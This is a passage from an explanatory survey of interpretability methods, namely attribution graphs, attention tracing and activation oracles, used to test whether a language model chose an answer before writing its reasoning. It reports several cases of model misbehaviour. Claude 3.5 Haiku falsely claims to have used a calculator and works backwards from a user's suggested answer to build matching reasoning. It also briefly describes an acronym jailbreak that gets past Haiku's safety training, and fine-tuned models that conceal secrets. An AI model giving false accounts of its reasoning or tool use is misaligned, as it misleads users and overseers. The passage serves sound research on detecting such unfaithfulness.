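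An investigator can recover part of the missing influence by building another graph for the first 48 in the reasoning. That graph would show what favoured 48 at that point, before there was an earlier 48 to copy. It would explain only the logits, though, and the model may have sampled 48 by chance when 24 was more likely. The experiment in the table's last row is more direct, but it requires the model to write the reasoning many times.

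A large direct contribution can also mislead. In the first worked graph, the prompt feature contributes +3.0 and the model answers 48. If the model had written a clearer derivation that contributed −5.0 instead of −2.0, the total would be −1.0 and the answer would probably be 24, even though the prompt feature would still contribute +3.0. A graph that traces 48 back to the problem statement therefore does not establish that the answer was settled there.

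### Why the model attended where it did

Because the attention weights are frozen, the graph can show that information moved from the problem statement to the final token, but not why the model attended to the problem statement. In the acronym example, the word "National" has almost no influence in the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by directing attention.

Sometimes a graph leaves out the part we want to understand. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chooses option B, 1945, when asked in which year the Second World War ended. The graph for "B" traces the answer to features on and just after the letter B in the list of options. This is accurate, but it doesn't explain how the model selected that option. Ameisen and colleagues write that they found many cases in which this limit makes their graphs "essentially useless".

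Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, introduced a remedy four months later. It relies on queries and keys being linear functions of the residual stream. If the residual stream at each token is a sum of features, with activations $f_i$ and directions $v_i$, then the score behind an attention weight is a sum over pairs of features:

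$$q_t \cdot k_s \;\propto\; \sum_{i,j} f_i(t)\, f_j(s)\; v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j \;+\; \text{terms with biases and errors}$$

The matrix $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. Each term measures how much a feature at the attending token $t$ and a feature at the attended token $s$ together raise or lower the score. The researchers list the largest terms for each head and record how much each head contributed to each edge of the graph.

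For the question about the war, they found a fairly small set of heads that tend to attend to tokens where a "correct answer" feature is active, and do so more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Interventions on those features supported this account. They could not determine how the model computed these features, because error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens.

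Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues expected the model to recall a banana's colour and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. Some attention heads attend strongly when the object and the colour match, and others when they clash. Steering a few features that feed these heads, from "yellow" to "red", turned "Yes" into "No". The same heads helped to judge whether 18 + 5 = 23, again with no clear sign that the model had computed the sum first. An early feature for "this is correct" may therefore come from a quick check of an answer already in the prompt, and doesn't show that the model had produced its own answer.

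In the triangle problem, this kind of analysis could show whether the final token attended to the problem statement because of the "say 48" feature there or for an unrelated reason. If the feature attracts attention, switching it off would also change what else the final token attends to, and the feature's true effect could be quite different from the 3.0 in the worked graph.

The number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. But sparse autoencoders don't replace the MLPs, so contributions that pass through an MLP are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied. The attention scores also don't fully explain the attention weights, because tokens compete for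 attention, and researchers still have to look by hand for why a head didn't attend to other tokens.

Attention heads can also compensate for one another. In one experiment, the researchers had to steer between 3% and 10% of all heads to change the output, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of the other heads. An intervention that doesn't freeze attention may therefore fail even when the graph correctly identified a path the model was using.

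A more recent approach includes attention in the graph from the start. OpenMOSS, an interpretability group, trained sparse replacements for the attention layers as well as the MLPs, and calls the result a complete replacement model. Lin, Chanin and Hanna announced in April 2026, in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, that anyone can generate such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on the website Neuronpedia. Each attention node has a list of the feature pairs that made it attend from one token to another.

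### Errors, hidden relays and silent features

Error nodes affect any claim about where an answer came from, because a path traced back to an error node has no known origin. Ameisen and colleagues measure this with a replacement score, the share of influence on the output that traces back to the words of the prompt rather than to an error node. In an example graph for the completion "telephone", the score was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder, so about 39% of the influence started at error nodes. With separate transcoders for each layer, the score was 0.37.

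Attribution graphs tend to have larger errors on unusual text. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, which it refused. They couldn't trace the refusal back to its source because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. A transcript in which a model argues with itself about demons and possessed fingers is also unlike most training text, so its graph may well contain large errors too. The researchers improved their scores most by switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders. Adding more features also helped, with diminishing returns.

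Cross-layer transcoders can make a computation look as if it finished in an earlier layer than it did. In many models, several layers in a row strengthen the same signal. A cross-layer feature can write to all later layers at once, so the graph may replace the whole series with one early feature. For the prompt `Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:`, a graph with per-layer transcoders contained a seven-step path of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version collapsed into layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it is less reliable about layers. Token positions are more reliable, because a transcoder feature reads and writes only at its own token. If the graph shows a "say 48" feature at the problem statement, the feature is at that position, even though its layer may be wrong.

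The graphs also show only active features, although the absence of a feature can decide an answer. For example, features for familiar names suppress Haiku's "can't answer" features. If the model hallucinates an answer because the "can't answer" features were inactive, the standard graph doesn't show them. In the triangle problem, a suppressed feature for 24 would also be missing. The remedy is to compare two similar prompts and include any feature that is active on at least one of them, but the researcher has to think of a suitable second prompt.

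### What the labels mean

A label such as "say 48" is a researcher's summary, and it may be too broad. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Each "say 'during'" feature was active on only some of the prompts, and larger transcoders had more specialised features. A "say 48" feature might respond only to 48 as an area, or only in geometry problems. A feature specific to one familiar problem would point to memorisation more strongly than a general one.

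Labels can also be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues checked their labels for addition features against every sum of two numbers below 100, and found numerous mistakes in the labels they had based on example passages alone. In one case, they had labeled a feature as representing any sum ending in 5, when it represented only a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Such a complete check is rarely possible outside arithmetic.

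*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automated both the grouping and the labelling. It describes each feature by two lists of numbers, one for how much each input token contributed to the feature and one for how much the feature contributed to each likely output. It groups features that have similar lists, uses a language model to propose descriptions, and has a second model predict the numbers from each description alone. It then scores each description by how well the predictions correlate with the real numbers. The system works with any kind of graph, but Arora and colleagues tested it on graphs made of raw MLP neurons, without transcoders.

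They compared the system's descriptions with an expert's on eight groups of neurons that Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, uses to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. For inputs, the average scores were almost equal, at 0.774 for the system and 0.779 for the expert. For effects on the output, the system scored higher, at 0.812 against 0.648. However, the system could submit the best of 20 attempts and a language model did the scoring, so the comparison probably favours the system somewhat. On the "say Austin" group, the closest equivalent to a "say 48" feature, the system scored 0.437 for inputs and the expert scored 0.665. An investigator would need an accurate description of those inputs to learn what had triggered an early answer.

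Some of the system's groups passed a causal test. When Arora and colleagues switched off a group labelled "Dallas Texas", the probability of "Austin" fell from 96.5% to 52.7%, and that of "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%. Switching off most of the other groups had little effect on the top answers. A person still has to choose the number of groups, which was 64 in this test.

### Long reasoning and the available tools

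Ameisen and colleagues demonstrated the method on short prompts, but a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before its answer. Hanna and colleagues point out that the number of active features grows in proportion to the length of the text, which slows the analysis and eventually makes the table of edges too large to handle. Ameisen and colleagues report 235 active features per token for Haiku, so at that rate a 5,000-token transcript would have more than a million. The number of possible edges grows roughly with the square of the number of active features.

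Researchers deal with this by building only part of the graph. They can start at the output, find the most influential nodes, trace those back, and stop at a set number of nodes, counting everything unexplored as error. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) limited its graphs to the 7,500 most influential feature nodes because larger graphs fit poorly in memory. For the 5,000-token transcript, that limit would keep less than 1% of the active features. The discarded nodes are individually the least influential, but an early preference for an answer might be spread over many weak features at many prompt tokens, and the limit could then remove much of it.

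The tools have become much easier to use since 2025. Hanna and colleagues' library builds graphs for open models with up to 14 billion parameters and runs interventions on them, and it can handle the smallest models in a free online notebook. It includes ready-made transcoders for models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. People who don't write code can build graphs for Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B on Neuronpedia, which has also added an interface for long prompts. Datta and colleagues cut off Qwen3-4B's reasoning sentence by sentence, so a researcher could compare the early forced answers with graphs from the same model.

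For models without existing transcoders, *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides an open library for training cross-layer transcoders and building graphs from them. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the same edge formula, with per-layer transcoders, to models that take images as well as text. All of these tools require a model's weights. Anthropic does not publish the weights of its Claude models, so outside researchers cannot rebuild the graph for the triangle problem or run the missing intervention on it.

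## What attribution graphs have found about outputs chosen early

Most of the evidence from attribution graphs about early choices comes from one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues traced its outputs on many kinds of prompt and found that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, which they call existence proofs, meaning that each shows that a mechanism occurs in some context but not how common it is. However, they chose the labels and groupings of features before measuring the effects of their interventions, so they could not adjust the labels to fit the results.

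### A rhyme chosen before its line

In the best-known case, Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A model could write such a line by picking a rhyme only when it reaches the last word, and the researchers expected to find that Haiku did this.

The graph for "rabbit" instead led back to the newline, the token that ends the first line. Features active on "it" fed features for the rhyming sound, which fed features on the newline for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". The candidate-word features then contributed to "say rabbit" features on the token just before the rhyme.

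To test this, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature from another poem. They made this change at one token at a time and measured the chance of a different last word. Only the change at the newline had any effect.

The same features also influenced the words before the rhyme. In a graph for the word "like", the "rabbit" features on the newline promoted features for comparisons, which suit a line ending in "starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features and had the model write the line again, it used a different construction that ended in "habit".

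In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting the feature for "rabbit" or "green" led the model to end its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After a first line about a bot named Claude, for example, the "green" injection produced "who tried to be helpful and green". One of the printed successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the feature may represent the animal more than the word, and the 70% figure may be slightly too high.

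This is good evidence that the model used an early activation, but weaker evidence that it had settled on the rhyme. Two candidates were active at the newline, which is more like a shortlist than a decision, and nobody checked whether the model would still choose "rabbit" if the line were edited to lead somewhere else. Injecting "green" strongly enough to override the rhyme may also have a larger effect than the feature has at its natural strength. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their transcoder lacked the right features for the other half, or the model doesn't always plan.

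### The same test on open models

Researchers have since looked for evidence that open models choose rhymes early. The researchers changed different tokens, which explains why their conclusions seem to conflict.

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) report the most positive result, from tests of 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations over lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for lines with another, and added 1.5 times the difference to the activations at a single token. When that token was the last word of the first line, the steering changed the rhyme in every model, usually about as often as the model rhymed correctly without steering. They conclude that this kind of planning is universal.

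That conclusion is a bit too strong. The last word of the first line sets the rhyme, so changing its activation changes the task, much as replacing the 4 in $(4+5)\times 3$ would. A model that improvised, using that word only when producing the rhyme, would respond to the change the same way.

Maar and colleagues found stronger evidence in the words before the rhyme. They took second lines that the models had written, removed the first line and the final word, and had the model supply the missing word. It chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, and lines steered toward a new rhyme led to that rhyme about as reliably as unsteered lines led to the original one. When Gemma 2 9B was steered from "-ing" to "-ight", a line that had ended "where true joy will sing" became "bathed in a golden light". This suggests that the models prepare for a rhyme while writing the line, though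 they may retrieve the sound from the first line as they go.

The graphs in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* show little sign of a plan in Qwen-3 models when the second line begins. As the line nears its end, "near end of line" features direct attention back to the end of the first line, and information about the rhyming sound moves forward from there. The paper counts a mechanism as planning only if an early representation causes the later word and also shapes the words in between so that the later word fits. Predicting the word from the representation is not enough, since a probe could predict the continuation of 0, 2, 4, 6 even if the model had no plan.

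The couplets mostly failed to meet that standard. Steering the rhyme features at the end of the first line produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time in the larger models. The largest, with 14 billion parameters, managed ordinary rhymes about 60% of the time. But the steered models were just as likely to reach the new rhyme from the original words as from the words they wrote under steering. Because this test kept the first line and the steering in place, it could miss a modest contribution from the words in between. Maar and colleagues removed both, which may explain why they found more preparation.

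A shorter task gave a clearer positive result. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model must write "an" if the next word will be "accountant". Only the 14-billion-parameter model did this reliably, and the smallest ones always wrote "a". Switching off the features for the planned noun made a correct "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made it more likely in cases the model had got wrong. In this task, the model chooses the noun only one word ahead and uses that choice to pick the article.

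Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested separately what the newline contains and how the model uses it. They first trained probes to predict the rhyming word the model would later write. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, a probe on the newline did clearly better than one on the first word of the next line, and the advantage generally grew with model size.

Ma and Rui then used activation patching, which replaces an activation with one from a run on a different prompt. For example, if the original first line ended in "fright" and the first line in the other prompt ended in "fear", the patch succeeded if the model's second line rhymed with "fear". The table gives the success rates when they patched every layer at one token.

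| Model | Patching the last word | Patching the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

In Qwen3-32B and the Llama model, the rhyme could be decoded at the newline, but neither model used it there. Gemma-3-27B did. When its activations were patched one layer at a time, the last word before the newline lost most of its influence around layer 30, just as the newline gained influence. Five attention heads carried most of the signal from that word to the newline. Patching only the route through those heads changed the rhyme in 57% of samples, close to the 63% from patching the newline's whole activation at the best layer. Patching random sets of heads had no effect.

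The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is far too large to be due to sampling. Maar and colleagues also found strong newline steering in Gemma-3-27B and in Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test. Size alone can't explain the pattern, since a 9-billion-parameter model has the mechanism and a 70-billion-parameter model apparently lacks it.

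*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports a negative result on four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Jacopin injected rhyme features at the newline and let the models write the whole line. With one set of transcoders for Gemma 2 2B, the injected word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, but the end of the line didn't rhyme with it. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out", where "around" was the injected word and "out" still rhymed with the original poem. Injecting a feature at the newline can therefore have a strong effect that is limited to the next word.

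Jacopin could not build attribution graphs with these transcoders, so he chose features by the words they promote and may have missed some that represent a plan. He therefore ran a patching test on Gemma 2 2B that needed no features. He took pairs of poems that were identical up to the last word of the third line and swapped their newline activations at every layer. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, against 4 without patching, a difference that chance could easily produce. The two activations differed, so the newline held some information about the word before it, but the model didn't use that information for the rhyme.

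Jacopin calls this a boundary condition and does not claim to refute the result for Haiku, which seems right. He also found that the choice of feature could greatly change the measured effect. In one small Qwen model, injecting one feature raised the target word's probability by a factor of 3.5, while injecting another raised it by a factor of 33,860 but still left it below 1%. A large ratio from one hand-picked feature is therefore a poor guide to how often a model's output would change.

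### A word the model spelled before representing it

Haiku does not always represent a word before writing it. Lindsey and colleagues studied a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training, in which the first letters of a harmless phrase spelled a dangerous word. Haiku was instructed to put the letters together and act on the result immediately. It spelled the word without representing it beforehand, began to comply, and refused after one sentence.

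According to the graph, separate paths extracted the letters of the hidden word and pushed the output toward them, but the model never combined the results into a representation of the whole word. On this account, the model started writing the word without recognising it. The research model in the previous section assembled "DAG" in a similar way. The output probabilities also fit this explanation, because the model had roughly a 10% chance of going wrong partway through the word.

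Writing the word was also not quite enough for the model to recognise the request. Features related to harmful requests were only weakly active at that point. When the researchers activated a feature for the full request there, the model could refuse at once, but steering with more general features for the word raised the chance of refusal to only 6%. The model apparently had to restate the request in its own text before it connected the word with what the user wanted.

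The prompt made the word highly predictable, so sampled answers could have agreed even if the model hadn't chosen the word early. But it is harder to show that a representation is absent than that it is present, because the transcoder may lack a relevant feature or an error node may contain the representation. Lindsey and colleagues didn't train a probe for the word, so it may still have been decodable. Their result shows that a model can produce a predictable output without the kind of planned-word feature they found in the rabbit poem.

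### Correct answers that attention missed

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports a study in which Haiku often gave the wrong answer to multiple-choice questions even though it represented the right one. Anthropic asks readers to treat the study like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting. The researchers wrote 129 questions with two options each, and Haiku answered all of them correctly. When they added a statement that the user meant to do harm with the answer, its accuracy fell to 48.1%.

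They considered whether the harmful context had changed what the model represented as true. A "correct answer" feature was less active than before, but in about 93% of cases it was still more active on the right option than on the wrong one.

Another possibility was that the model selected the right answer as usual and a later step flipped it. If so, the attention heads that normally pick out the correct option (like those behind the answer "1945" in the previous section) would still have attended to it. But the interference came earlier, in the attention scores. These heads often attended to the wrong option, so Anthropic ruled out a later flip.

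The researchers traced much of the drop in accuracy to a "refuse and redirect" feature, which tends to be active when the model declines a harmful request and offers an alternative. At the attending token, this feature interacted with "harm detection" features on the options and lowered the options' attention scores. It barely interacted with the "correct answer" feature. Steering against the "refuse and redirect" feature restored accuracy to 93%, even when the steering was applied only to the queries of some middle-layer heads.

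The correct answer was therefore decodable, but the model often failed to use it. The steering result also shows that the model used the "refuse and redirect" feature. Neither finding means the wrong letter was settled, because the questions involved no written reasoning to remove or contradict.

Disrupted attention, which leaves the two options with similar scores, probably explains the 48.1% accuracy better than the idea that the model knows the answer and withholds it on purpose. A model that deliberately chose the wrong option would score close to zero on two-option questions. But disrupted attention is an incomplete explanation, because suppressing "harm detection" on the correct option didn't reliably fix the answer, while boosting it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. Anthropic suggests that many features across several layers may jointly detect harm.

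### Reasoning worked backwards from a suggested answer

Lindsey and colleagues also examined three short mathematics problems in which, unlike in the cases so far, the answer follows written reasoning. In one, Haiku needed the square root of 0.64, and the graph shows that it used the square root of 64, which matches the step it wrote.

In the second, the model needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't work out directly. It gave a number and claimed to have used a calculator, though it had none. The graph contains no sign of a real calculation. The researchers conclude that the model was probably guessing, but they allow that it may have done some computation their method missed.

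The third problem also required the cosine of 23,423, which the model would then multiply by 5. This time the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was about 0.8. In the graph, the 0.8 depends on the user's 4 and on the coming multiplication by 5:

$$\text{needed value} = \frac{\text{suggested answer}}{\text{next multiplier}} = \frac{4}{5} = 0.8$$

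The model had worked backwards to find a step that would lead to the user's answer. A reader checking the arithmetic could easily miss this, because the true cosine (in radians) is about 0.755, which rounds to 0.8.

Two further tests support the graph. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 shifted the model's output away from 0.8, and changing the suggested answer consistently made the reasoning end at the new suggestion. In the square-root problem, changing the suggestion did not change the final answer, although the model's reasoning sometimes included second-guessing.

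This case is closer to an answer decided before the reasoning than the rabbit poem is. As the previous section described, a graph for the final answer takes the written reasoning as given. Here the researchers traced a number inside the reasoning instead, so their graph shows how the prompt influenced what the model wrote on the way to its answer.

The experiments show that the model used the suggested answer, but not that the answer was settled before the reasoning began, because nobody removed the reasoning or replaced it with a correct value for the cosine. The graph also doesn't explain why the model attended to the suggestion. The researchers had a clear guess about what they would find, and they describe the example as somewhat artificial. An auditor with a long transcript and no obvious hint in the prompt would have a much harder job.

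A model's written account of its reasoning can also be wrong when nobody has suggested an answer. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1, not the parallel paths in its attribution graph.

### Comparing circuits with the written reasoning

Lindsey and colleagues wondered whether an automatic classifier could detect unfaithful reasoning from attribution graphs. In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) built one called CIE-Scorer for Llama 3.1 8B.

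For each sentence of the reasoning, it selects a few tokens where the model was uncertain and where a different token would have changed what followed. It builds a small attribution graph around them, and a neural network compresses that graph into a vector, $x_k^{\text{int}}$. A second vector for each sentence, $x_i^{\text{ext}}$, represents the displayed reasoning. The system links the sentences in each set according to their order and similarity, and then calculates how badly the two sets match:

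$$s = \min_{\pi} \sum_{i,j,k,l} \Big[\alpha\,\big(A^{\text{ext}}_{ij} - A^{\text{int}}_{kl}\big)^2 + (1-\alpha)\,\big\|x^{\text{ext}}_i - x^{\text{int}}_k\big\|^2\Big]\,\pi_{ik}\,\pi_{jl}$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the strength of the link from sentence $i$ to sentence $j$, $\pi$ pairs sentences across the two sets, and $\alpha$ sets the relative weight of comparing links and comparing sentences. If the score $s$ exceeds a threshold, the system labels the reasoning unfaithful.

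Shen and colleagues tested CIE-Scorer on four sets of questions. People had labelled the transcripts for two faults: reasoning that rationalises an answer already chosen, and steps that don't really support the answer. The table compares CIE-Scorer with a language model acting as judge and with CRV, an earlier circuit-based method. Each cell gives accuracy, then F1, which combines the share of flagged transcripts that are unfaithful with the share of unfaithful transcripts that are flagged.

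| Questions | CIE-Scorer | Language-model judge | CRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogicQA (logic) | 69.0 / 60.8 | 52.9 / 59.4 | Out of memory |
| TruthfulQA (facts) | 78.0 / 71.5 | 61.1 / 67.3 | 68.0 / 66.7 |
| AQuA (mathematics) | 77.0 / 72.8 | 73.7 / 70.3 | 63.0 / 62.8 |
| HLE-Bio (biology) | 78.0 / 79.7 | 70.2 / 69.2 | Out of memory |

CIE-Scorer also beat the other baselines, which included cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes into it and tracking the probability of the answer. But some of the margins are small. On HLE-Bio, one method based on answer probabilities reached an F1 of 76.2. CIE-Scorer also had the advantage of training on human labels, which a prompted judge or a test that inserts mistakes doesn't need. The circuits seem to contribute to its accuracy, which fell from 69% to 60% on LogicQA and from 78% to 67% on TruthfulQA without the network that encodes them.

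Training lowers the score $s$ for transcripts that people labelled faithful and raises it for the others, so a high score means that a transcript resembles those the annotators rejected. The annotators judged by observable signs of unfaithfulness, without an independent record of how the model reached its answer, so $s$ is not quite a direct measurement of the gap between what a model computes and what it writes. Even the vectors for the displayed reasoning are averages of the model's own activations at layer 15.

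A detector trained on one kind of question doesn't always work on another. A detector trained on HLE-Bio had as good an F1 score on LogicQA as one trained on LogicQA. But when either the training or the test questions came from AQuA, most F1 scores were less than half those of detectors trained and tested on the same kind of question.

To save memory, CIE-Scorer keeps source features in its graphs only at the tokens it selected within each sentence of the reasoning. This is the most serious limit for locating an early decision, because a feature on the prompt, like "say 48" in the triangle problem, would not appear as a source. The system may correctly flag reasoning that rationalises an answer, but it can't show that the model had chosen that answer before it began to write.

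## How activation oracles turn activations into explanations

Attribution graphs take a lot of work to read. With an activation oracle, a researcher can record the activation at the last token of the prompt and ask which answer the model is about to give. The oracle replies in a sentence or two, but unlike a graph, the reply doesn't show the steps behind it. Its value therefore depends on how the oracle learned to read activations and on what it could have inferred without them.

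### From Patchscopes to activation oracles

Patchscopes and SelfIE, both from 2024, used a language model with no extra training. A researcher takes an activation from one run of the model and inserts it into a second run, at a position the prompt asks the model to describe. The results depend heavily on details such as the size of the inserted vector. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried SelfIE at five vector sizes and kept the best description each time. These descriptions of an open model's features scored 40 out of 100 for agreement with existing labels, while a version of the same model trained for the task scored 76.

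*LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) introduced training a second model to answer questions about a target model's activations. The training used conversations in which the target had an instruction, such as to act like a pirate. Another language model, which could see the instruction, supplied the correct answers.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) kept this approach but trained the oracle on a much wider range of tasks, so that it might also handle questions unlike any in its training. The paper appeared at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, with the same main results as the preprint.

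### Passing an activation to the oracle

The target model processes its prompt, and the researcher saves the activations $v_1, \dots, v_K$ from $K$ chosen tokens at one layer. The researcher then writes a separate prompt for the oracle, consisting of the layer number, $K$ placeholder tokens (Karvonen and colleagues use question marks) and the question, in that order.

The oracle processes this prompt like any other text until the end of its second layer. By then it has computed an activation $h_i$ of its own at each placeholder. The researcher adds the target's activation to it, rescaled to the same length:

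$$h_i' = h_i + \|h_i\|\,\frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|}$$

The double bars mean the length of a vector. After this step, the oracle runs its remaining layers and writes an answer one token at a time.

Real activations have thousands of entries, but this example uses two. Suppose $h = (3, 4)$, which has length 5, and $v = (80, 60)$, which has length 100. Dividing $v$ by its length gives $(0.8, 0.6)$, and multiplying by 5 gives $(4, 3)$. Adding this to $h$ gives $h' = (7, 7)$. The result would be the same if $v$ were $(8, 6)$, because the oracle receives the direction of the target's activation but not its length. This lets the oracle accept vectors of very different sizes, including differences between two activations, but it loses any information in the length.

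Pan and colleagues replaced the placeholder's activation instead of adding to it. When Karvonen and colleagues tried this after the second layer, the activations at the placeholders grew 100,000-fold during training, so the team switched to addition. For their largest model, adding the vector after the first layer instead of the second lowered the scores by 1% to 11%.

The oracle usually starts as a copy of the target. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language* (2026) explains that the two models share all their weights except small sets of added weights called adapters. This presumably makes the activations easier to read, but it also gives the oracle most of the target's knowledge and skills. If the target can work out that $(4+5)\times 3$ is 27, so can the oracle. It may then recover the question from the activation and work out the answer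 itself, which researchers call text inversion.

Anthropic describes a related problem, in which an oracle makes an inference that the target model has not made. For example, the target's activations may represent several clues that a user is Irish without representing that conclusion, and the oracle might infer it from the clues. Similarly, an oracle might use the numbers in a problem to calculate an answer that the target had not yet reached.

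### A million training examples

Karvonen and colleagues trained each oracle for an open model on about one million examples, from three kinds of task:

| Task | Examples | What the oracle has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Context prediction | 600,000 | Predict the text just before or just after the chosen tokens |
| Classification | 336,000 | Answer yes-or-no questions, such as "Is this sentiment positive?" |
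| System prompts | 64,000 | Answer questions about the target's instructions, such as "What is the assistant's tone?" |

Context prediction needs no hand-written answers, so it is easy to scale up. Half of its text comes from web pages and half from recorded chats. The oracle must predict a random number of tokens, up to 20 according to the paper's main text or 50 according to its appendix. These tokens never overlap with the ones whose activations it receives.

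Predicting the text that follows is the training task most similar to reading the target model's answer before the model gives it. But the target wrote little or none of that text, so the oracle learns how such a passage is likely to continue, which may differ from what the target was about to write.

The activations came from layers 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the target model. Karvonen and colleagues used the 50% layer for the main tests. Classification also worked well at depths of 33% and 66%, which were not included in training, but much less well in the first tenth of the model.

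Researchers built activation oracles for Qwen3-8B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Haiku 3.5. Training took about 10 hours on one H100 chip for the Qwen model, 12 for the Gemma model, and 90 chip-hours on the newer H200 for the Llama model. The Gemma oracle took a small fraction of the compute estimated for training a cross-layer transcoder on the same model. Unlike the others, the Claude Haiku 3.5 oracle learned from a single middle layer, predicted only preceding text, and had all its weights retrained, so results from the open models may not carry over to it exactly.

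### Finding what fine-tuned models conceal

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on target models with secrets that fine-tuning had introduced. The oracles had not been trained on activations from these fine-tuned models, and the prompt text did not reveal the secrets.

In the first test, each of 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B gave hints about a secret word but avoided writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. Other versions of the model answered as if the user were a man or a woman, while denying that they knew the user's gender. The oracle identified that gender correctly 97% of the time, again more often than the earlier methods that used internals.

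A version of Llama 3.3 70B followed hidden instructions encoded in its prompt. The oracle recovered 59% of them, compared with 52% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. A method that used only the model's text did better than both, by having the model continue a user message that began with words like "The secret is". The oracle did at least as well as this method at recovering the secret word and the user's gender.

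The last test was to identify the topic of a model's fine-tuning, such as risky financial advice. The oracle received the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' activations on an unrelated request for a joke. An automated investigator read ten of the oracle's descriptions, questioned both models and proposed an explanation. The average score was 2 out of 5, about the same as with an earlier method that needed tuning for the task. A score of 2 means the investigator identified the topic. Higher scores required noticing that something was wrong with the model, but only one of the six models misbehaved much outside its topic, so 2 was close to the highest achievable score.

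For each of the three tests on secrets, Karvonen and colleagues wrote two oracle prompts by hand, chose the better one using separate validation prompts, and reported its results. This is fair, and the earlier methods had been tuned too. But someone investigating a single strange transcript has no validation set with known answers, so they will probably get somewhat worse results.

No test required the oracle to predict a final answer. The tests are still relevant to the triangle problem because a memorised 48 would also be stored in the model's weights and missing from the prompt. An oracle can sometimes recover such information, although it named the wrong secret word about four times in five.

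### Asking whether a model already favours an answer

To find out whether a model favoured 48 as soon as it had read the triangle problem, an investigator has to choose a token, a layer, a question and a number of samples.

The token should come from the prompt, because an activation from the reasoning may reflect what the model has just written. The relevant information may not be at the last token of the prompt, although that is the obvious choice. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) studied models that conceal a word and found that explanations from a related method named the word at only 14% to 27% of positions.

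An oracle can give better answers when it receives activations from more tokens. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) asked an oracle why Qwen3-8B was about to backtrack in its reasoning. Its answers scored 1.26 out of 5 when it received only the last activation and 2.10 when it received the last 50. For the secret-word test, however, Karvonen and colleagues got better results from a single token at the start of the assistant's turn than from the whole sequence. Activations from every token of a mathematics problem would also make it easier for the oracle to recover the problem and solve it itself, so an answer of "48" from a single activation is probably better evidence that the model had already computed it.

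The best layer varies as well. Karvonen and colleagues recovered secrets better at 50% depth than at 75%, while Bauer and colleagues got their best single-layer results at 62%. An investigator who doesn't know where an answer might be can try several depths, but should report every result. If they tried 20 combinations of token and layer and published only the one that produced "48", that result would be very weak evidence.

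The wording of a question can supply the answer. "Is the model going to answer 48?" gives the oracle a number to agree with, a problem that "What answer will the model give?" avoids. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles built from Qwen models often reply "No" regardless of the question. On a test for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, one oracle's accuracy was 0.50, the same as guessing. But the difference between its logits for "Yes" and "No" gave an AUC of 0.83, so the logits contained useful information that its replies did not show.

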